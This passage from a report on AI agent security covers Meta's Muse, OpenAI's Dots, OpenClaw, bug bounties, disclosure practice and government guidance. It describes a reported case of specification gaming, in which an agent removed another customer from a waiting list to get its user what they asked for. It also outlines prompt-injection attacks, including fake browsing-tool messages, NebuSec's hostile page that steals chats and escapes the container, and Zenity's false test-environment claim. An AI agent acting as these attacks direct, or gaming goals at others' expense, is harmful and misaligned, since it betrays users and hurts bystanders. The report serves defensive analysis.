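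| Reward | Flaw | Relation to the published design |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Outside requests could pass as internal ones and read conversations and access tokens on Meta's test machines | Meta fixed it during early testing, months before the launch |
| $90,000 | A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take forbidden actions | Meta expected such attacks, but the safeguards against them failed |
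| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got one-time passcodes past a filter that hides them in emails | The codes arrive by email, outside the protected password store |
| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could open an attacker's page inside Muse's app and possibly obtain credentials | The flaw was on the user's phone, outside the cloud machine |
| $1,000 | Someone with access to a Mac could misuse Muse's automatic updates to run code | The flaw was on the user's computer, outside the cloud machine |

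The fake browsing messages are a practical example of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Meta didn't publish the false alarm rate. An attack adapted to evade the classifiers might still get through.

The largest reward was for an ordinary login flaw. One of Meta's servers trusted any request with a certain label, which only an internal component was supposed to add. When engineers moved the system to a new setup, outside requests began to carry the label too. Meta hasn't disclosed how many test machines this exposed or whether it cancelled the affected access tokens.

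The five rewards add up to $531,000, less than half of what Meta paid. The other 59 findings may include further failures of the published design, or they may all be minor bugs. The total also doesn't indicate how many flaws remain, only that many people have looked for them.

### NebuSec's attack on the inner layers

The most serious published attack on Muse came from the security company NebuSec. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported on 24 November that it needed only a single malicious web page. The Arabic-language report in El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* describes how the attack worked:

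1. Muse opens the hostile page while carrying out a task.
2. The page copies the user's conversations and the agent's memories to an outside server. It can also change them. The user sees no request for approval.
3. The attacker combines a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with another in the Linux kernel and takes full control of the user's virtual machine.
4. From there, the attacker can reach the stored passwords and access tokens, as well as Sentinel itself.

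This contradicts the published design more directly than the other findings do. Sheasha had written that the agent doesn't see real credentials and can't override Sentinel. The design was meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong inside the cell, and for this user it failed to do so. Both of Sheasha's statements arguably remained literally true, because it was the attacker's code that broke through and not the model.

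The weak point was the kernel, because Muse's runtime cell is a Linux container and shares a kernel with the machine it runs on. An attacker who controls that kernel, which is part of Muse's trusted computing base, controls both the cell and the protected services outside it.

The virtual machine contained the attack. NebuSec could not break into the server that hosts the machines or reach other users' data, so Meta's claim about keeping users apart held up in this test. Layered defence helped here, since the same flaws in a system without separate virtual machines might have exposed many users at once. The KVM escapes were so alarming because an attacker who combined one with NebuSec's method could have gone from one hostile web page to other people's mailboxes.

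Using a model that scores better on prompt injection tests would do little to prevent this attack. The model only had to open a page, which is a normal part of its use, and the attack then exploited flaws in ordinary software.

NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory test, not on real users. NebuSec says Meta's developers fixed the flaws before it published its findings. According to El Balad, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or said whether anyone's data had been accessed before they were made.

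### What OpenAI claimed for Dots

Three weeks after Muse's launch, OpenAI set out its security claims for Dots, its hosted personal agents, in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The design described there broadly resembles Meta's. Each agent has its own computer and a protected workspace, users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. OpenAI's main promise is to "keep important decisions in your hands".

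How much control the user keeps depends on the details of each approval. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* explains that purchases through ChatGPT's own wallet require approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Dots can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website. The article therefore recommends setting one rule for all spending and telling the agent that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. It also suggests never letting the agent send an email until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients.

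These rules are sensible, but they are just text that a user types. How well they resist prompt injection depends on whether OpenAI's separate check enforces them or only the model does.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, with its admission of known vulnerabilities in Dots, is again more cautious than the launch material.

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a security test of Dots. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that the security company Cathedral would help it search for weaknesses using OpenAI's own models. That project covers OpenAI's systems in general. Cathedral is working as OpenAI's partner, whereas Wiz examined Moltbook uninvited.

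Muse's much longer public list of flaws is poor evidence that Dots is safer. People downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, and Meta offered large rewards for breaking it. Meta also described its defences in detail, which gave researchers specific claims to test. OpenAI did not extend Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan until December, so many fewer people have been able to examine it.

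## How companies, users and governments respond to the warnings

Makers of agent platforms usually respond to a reported weakness in one or more of five ways: they fix it, pay the finder, warn users, dispute its severity or declare it out of scope. After a researcher found that a hostile link could expose a Muse user's virtual machine, Meta lowered its own severity rating for the flaw and made the app's safety warning clearer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

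### Fixes, bounties and warnings

A fix is the most useful response, but it can be slow when many companies build on the same standard. The security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, including software from Amazon Web Services. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that by late November fixes existed for the five flaws Alt had made public, but not for many of those it had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or Alt may have waited for fixes before publishing, as finders often do. The headline attributes the flaws to "Anthropic tech", but Anthropic only introduced the standard, and the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

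Paying a bounty doesn't protect users unless they also learn about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid bounties for flaws in their agents but published no advisories and added no entries to the public register of software flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report on its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then later paid $500. Anthropic expanded the security section of its documentation.

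Failing to disclose a flaw does less harm when the maker runs the software and can update it for everyone. But these flaws affected integrations that customers install themselves, and some customers deliberately stay on an older version. Their security scanners check the public register of flaws, so the scanners will not flag the old version if the register has no entry for it.

Some warnings come with features that reduce the danger. In October 2025, during the launch week of OpenAI's Atlas browser, users showed that hidden "copy to clipboard" actions in a web page's buttons could exploit it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI referred reporters to a statement by its security chief, Dane Stuckey. He listed a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, which an attacker would want. He also listed a "Watch Mode", which is meant to keep the user aware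 when the agent is on a sensitive site, but it helps only if the user is paying attention.

### What OpenClaw rules out

OpenClaw has published an unusually detailed list of security reports it will close without action. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its operator gave it, so OpenClaw does not support sharing one agent among users who might attack each other. Such users need separate installations, preferably on separate machines. OpenClaw therefore closes reports that assume hostile users on one installation, as well as reports that one agent can read another's sessions by default.

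An earlier version of the documentation assumed a single trusted operator, while a later one also permits a team whose members trust each other.

This makes some of the research harder to interpret. Pirch and colleagues got OpenClaw to reveal one user's secret to another, and the researchers who spent two weeks with six live agents obtained private emails from agents that were not theirs. OpenClaw's developers could reply that both teams used the software in a way its documentation advises against. That fairly answers the claim that they broke a promise, but it does little to protect people who share an agent without having read the documentation. As Tangermann points out in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, nothing in the software stops them from doing so.

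The exclusion of prompt injection is harder to justify on these grounds, because it also applies to agents with only one user. For example, a stranger's email might make the assistant send out the owner's tax documents. If the assistant was allowed to send mail, the attack did not bypass any policy, login check or sandbox, so OpenClaw would close a report about it.

OpenClaw openly explains why it closes reports of model manipulation. It tells operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then what the agent may do, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. Christodorescu and colleagues would agree with nearly all of this advice. Closing the reports also saves the maintainers from processing repeated variants of a weakness they cannot patch. But it leaves operators to limit the agent themselves, and by default OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking.

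### What the makers concede

Makers and researchers mostly agree about prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI compared it to online scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. When its automated attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI can also add techniques it has seen real attackers use to this process.

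When Zenity presented its attacks on Atlas in August 2026, OpenAI called prompt injection an area of active research, according to Gulf News. When it launched Dots, OpenAI admitted that they had known vulnerabilities, and Meta predicted at Muse's launch that some attacks would get through.

OpenAI's long-term goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". This is a lower standard than never being fooled, since competent colleagues also fall for scams. However, the comparison doesn't account for how many people use the same model. An email that fools one colleague may not fool the next, but an attacker who finds one that fools the model can send it to all of its users until OpenAI notices.

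The main disagreement is about what to do while the risk remains. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI kept offering Atlas, which it has since discontinued, and advised users to use logged-out mode when a task didn't need an account, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as asking the agent to review their mail and do whatever is needed.

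Only part of this advice helps with the email assistant, which can't do its job while logged out of the user's account. A narrow request, such as answering only people who ask about Thursday's meeting, makes an attack harder, but the assistant still has to read a stranger's email to find out whether it is about the meeting.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security company Cathedral gave conflicting accounts of a test in which AI agents attacked ordinary business software. Although the agents were not the target, the dispute illustrates a problem that affects most security research on agents. Researchers and the company can agree on nearly all the facts about a finding but disagree about how much those facts matter.

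Cathedral, an AI startup founded only months earlier by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic's security through its bug bounty programme. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic, like many other companies, uses for sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

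Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

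#### How hard the break-in was

The 12-hour figure excludes earlier failed attempts. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' tools. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* attributes those days to Cathedral's human researchers and the success to its agents, which makes the agents look far better than the people. If people and agents attacked different targets, as Anthropic's account suggests, the comparison is weak evidence of which is the better attacker.

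Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This is evidence that the monitoring worked at least partly, but it doesn't show how much the agents did before the first alert, or whether a criminal trying to stay hidden would have triggered one.

#### How serious it was

In its draft report, Cathedral presented the result as a warning to every American company and evidence of a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

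Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at The Washington Post's request and considered its findings significant. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Other security researchers described the case as a lapse in basic security hygiene, not a sophisticated AI attack, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

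These judgements are reasonably consistent. Losing salary records and internal messages is a serious breach for any company. The claim about national security depends on what an attacker could have reached next, and nobody has shown a route from the sales systems to the model weights.

#### Whether Cathedral followed the rules

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Both claims could be true, since a tester can look at very little data and still not report everywhere it went in the systems. Only the access logs could settle the dispute, and Anthropic and its suppliers hold most of them.

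Testers in bug bounty programmes who stop as soon as they find a way in can't prove how much damage an intruder could do, so the company can call the flaw minor. Continuing gives them stronger evidence, but they see more private data and are more likely to break a rule. Clear rules on how far to go and on keeping a full log would make such disputes easier to resolve.

Each side had a commercial reason to prefer its own version of events. Cathedral sells security tools, has recent contracts with three US federal agencies and is valued at $1.4 billion, Inc. Russia reports. (TechRadar mistakenly gives this as Anthropic's valuation, which was more than a thousand times higher.) Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the news broke hours after it filed to do so. OpenAI announced its own partnership with Cathedral a few days later, so the dispute evidently did not deter every potential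 customer.

### What makers disclose

Disputes like this one would matter less if developers regularly published tests of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety, filled in from documentation, websites, demos and correspondence with the developers.

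| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from the maker's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| A bug bounty or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to a case study in the same paper, however, only two agents had one, including ChatGPT Agent. Many other agents run on models that have system cards, but testing a model doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's developer added. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, these additions made a large difference even when the model was the same.

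Six times as many agent makers invite reports of flaws as have documented outside tests. One likely reason is that a bounty programme lets the maker decide what to publish about each finding, while an independent test may produce a result the maker dislikes. Bounties also tend to reward single flaws, so they are a poor substitute for a measurement that is comparable across products.

Agents that automate business processes had the most gaps, with no public information in 66 percent of the safety fields, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in only one. Salt Labs later got the Manus agent to run a program hidden in an email.

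A company may have tested its agent even if the field is blank, and it may share the results privately with business customers. Staufer and colleagues did not run their own tests on the agents. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but fewer than a quarter responded and only four offered substantive comments. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

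The Index is also a year old and predates Muse and Dots, whose makers both published long descriptions of their defences. OpenAI published test results for Dots as well, which only a minority of those in the Index had done.

### Whether users listen

People have adopted some agents quickly despite the warnings. Muse topped the download charts shortly after its American launch, with about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. Companies were already trying agents before then. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in the summer of 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them.

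Gulf News describes the adoption of browser agents as modest and attributes this partly to their slowness. They are slow because they typically take repeated screenshots of a page and process each one before acting. Modest adoption alone therefore doesn't show that the security warnings have deterred users.

How people set up their agents is more informative than how many install them. Tangermann reports that Gen Threat Labs found more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attacks from the internet. Some owners may never have seen a warning, and others may have read one but misjudged their settings. The seller whose Muse gave out his home address misjudged a setting in this way.

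Some people limit what they share. The journalist who reported that case for Engadget had connected only two non-Meta accounts (OpenTable and Spotify) to Muse, because little could go wrong with either. The same article suggests that cute mascots distract people from how much access these products request. That is plausible, but it is one writer's opinion, and both confused users in the article considered themselves tech-savvy.

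The researchers who ran the two-week experiment with OpenClaw wrote that people do not yet widely understand what it means to delegate authority to a persistent agent. They based this on their experience with the agents, not on a survey of users.

None of this evidence can show whether the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. Muse might have been even more popular without them, or just as popular. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't see a particular warning, and record which accounts they connected and which requests they approved. Meta recently changed the safety warning in Muse, so it could compare how often people clicked "allow" before and after the change. It would need to account for differences between users, because those who joined in the first weeks were probably more adventurous than those who came later.

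### Amazon's block on Muse

Websites can restrict agents whether or not users heed warnings. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its marketplace soon after launch and notified users, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*.

Amazon gave two main reasons. Its terms require agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in each web request, and Muse had not done so when it made purchases. Amazon was also concerned that Muse, which it described as an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", could see account pages and purchase histories. Meta is reportedly strengthening Muse's data protection, including with a planned encrypted "Confidential VM". That might reassure customers about Meta's access to their data, but it wouldn't identify agents to Amazon.

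Muse is not unusual in this respect. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the Index published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check, and 6 explicitly presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent went further than the others by attaching a cryptographic signature to its requests, which websites can verify with a published key. A signature is more reliable than identifying text, which anyone can copy.

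Identifying agents helps security because a shop that recognises them can demand a second confirmation before an expensive order, or cut off an agent that behaves strangely. But identification doesn't detect prompt injection. If a malicious page takes over a properly signed agent, the agent's fraudulent orders will still carry a valid signature.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in blocking outside agents, although SC Media's account mentions only its stated reasons. It runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a customer who shops through Meta's agent has less reason to use Rufus or browse Amazon's pages. Rufus also once placed an order at the request of an Atlas browser that Zenity had hijacked. Blocking outside agents would have stopped that attack before it reached Rufus, so Amazon has both commercial and security reasons to block them, and it is hard for anyone outside the company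 to tell how much each one counted.

Amazon had earlier sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. Perplexity argues that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches content for a user, and so need not obey rules that websites wrote for automated crawlers. According to SC Media, a court dismissed the case but did not bar Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. A shop can therefore block an agent even if the user has authorized it.

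Perplexity's argument has some merit, because a person may ask a friend to do their shopping. But the friend would not normally send the shopping history to a company's servers, or buy something because a product review contained an instruction to do so.

### Advice from governments

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

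Taken literally, this rules out the email assistant for most offices, since almost every work mailbox contains something sensitive. But the guidance is not entirely consistent. Its conclusion, which ASIS International quotes, recommends introducing agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low‑risk tasks", which implies that organisations expect to move on to others.

The summary from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists limits on access, layered defences, identity management, human oversight, threat modelling and regular assessments, but omits the strictest advice, which is to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. It also notes that organisations are increasingly building agents into "mission-critical environments", so some were evidently already going beyond that advice when it was published.

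In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals, recommending that a person review and approve what an agent does. It was responding to an incident that involved no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes how an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for, and could not undo the change. The directorate calls this specification gaming, or achieving the literal goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. An approval step would have helped only if the approval request had made clear that another customer would lose their place.

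The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already given developers more specific advice in a December 2025 post by David C. He favours safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do, such as send the owner a message. This would stop the theft of the tax documents, but it would also stop the assistant from checking the owner's calendar to answer a legitimate question about Thursday.

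David C also recommends recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. He links his advice to the European standard ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems in general.

China has also been alarmed by the spread of OpenClaw, according to the headline of another Futurism report linked in Tangermann's article. The allied agencies' guidance makes recommendations, so its effect depends on whether organisations choose to follow them.

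### Are the warnings overstated?

Many of the strongest warnings come from companies that sell security products. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, for example, states that malicious instructions hidden in skills "will get added to the assistant's memory". In the large marketplace surveys, researchers confirmed well under 1 percent of skills as malicious, so most users who install a few skills will probably never encounter a malicious one. A reader of the company's article could easily think the risk is higher.

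A commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, and the central claims hold up when other people check them. Palo Alto Networks writes that OpenClaw lacks enforceable boundaries between untrusted content and powerful tools. Pirch and colleagues, who have no security product to sell, reached a similar conclusion by attacking OpenClaw. OpenAI and OpenClaw both say that prompt injection remains unsolved, even though they lose customers or users if people take the problem seriously.

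Another objection is that demonstrations are unrealistic. Researchers choose the task, build the hostile page and retry until something works, and they seldom publish how often they failed. That is a good reason not to treat a demonstration as a measurement of risk, but the tricks themselves can still be realistic. Zenity, for instance, used two that a criminal can also use for free. It told Atlas that it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users, and it took advantage of filters built to catch English-language threats.

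The best argument for calm is that known losses are small compared with how much people use agents. Millions of people use them, yet the published accounts of the best-known prompt injection exploits identify no victims. Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data through EchoLeak. If attacks were both easy and profitable, more people would probably have reported losing money.

The researchers answer, in part, that such thefts are hard to notice. Even a low rate of theft can also produce many victims. If attackers succeeded each year against 1 in every 10,000 users of a product with 5 million users, any one user could reasonably ignore the risk, but there would still be 500 victims a year, many of whom would have no reason to suspect their assistant.

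David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection as companies build language models into most of their applications. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. On that timetable, prompt injection, which was named in 2022, would be at its worst in the mid-2030s, so a small number of attacks in 2026 would not be reassuring.

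The analogy could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The makers of hosted agents can update millions of users overnight, which nobody could do for the world's websites in 2010, so the peak might be lower or come sooner. But the breaches of the 2000s pushed developers towards a fix that already existed, and David C himself says prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A wave of breaches might therefore only lead people to give agents less access.

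Limiting an agent's access still leaves it useful for some tasks. Engadget's cautious writer connected only two outside accounts but still had Muse track prices, build a recipe book from saved Instagram videos and collect published articles on one page. But an assistant that answers email would lose its usefulness without access to the mailbox, which is also where strangers can reach it.
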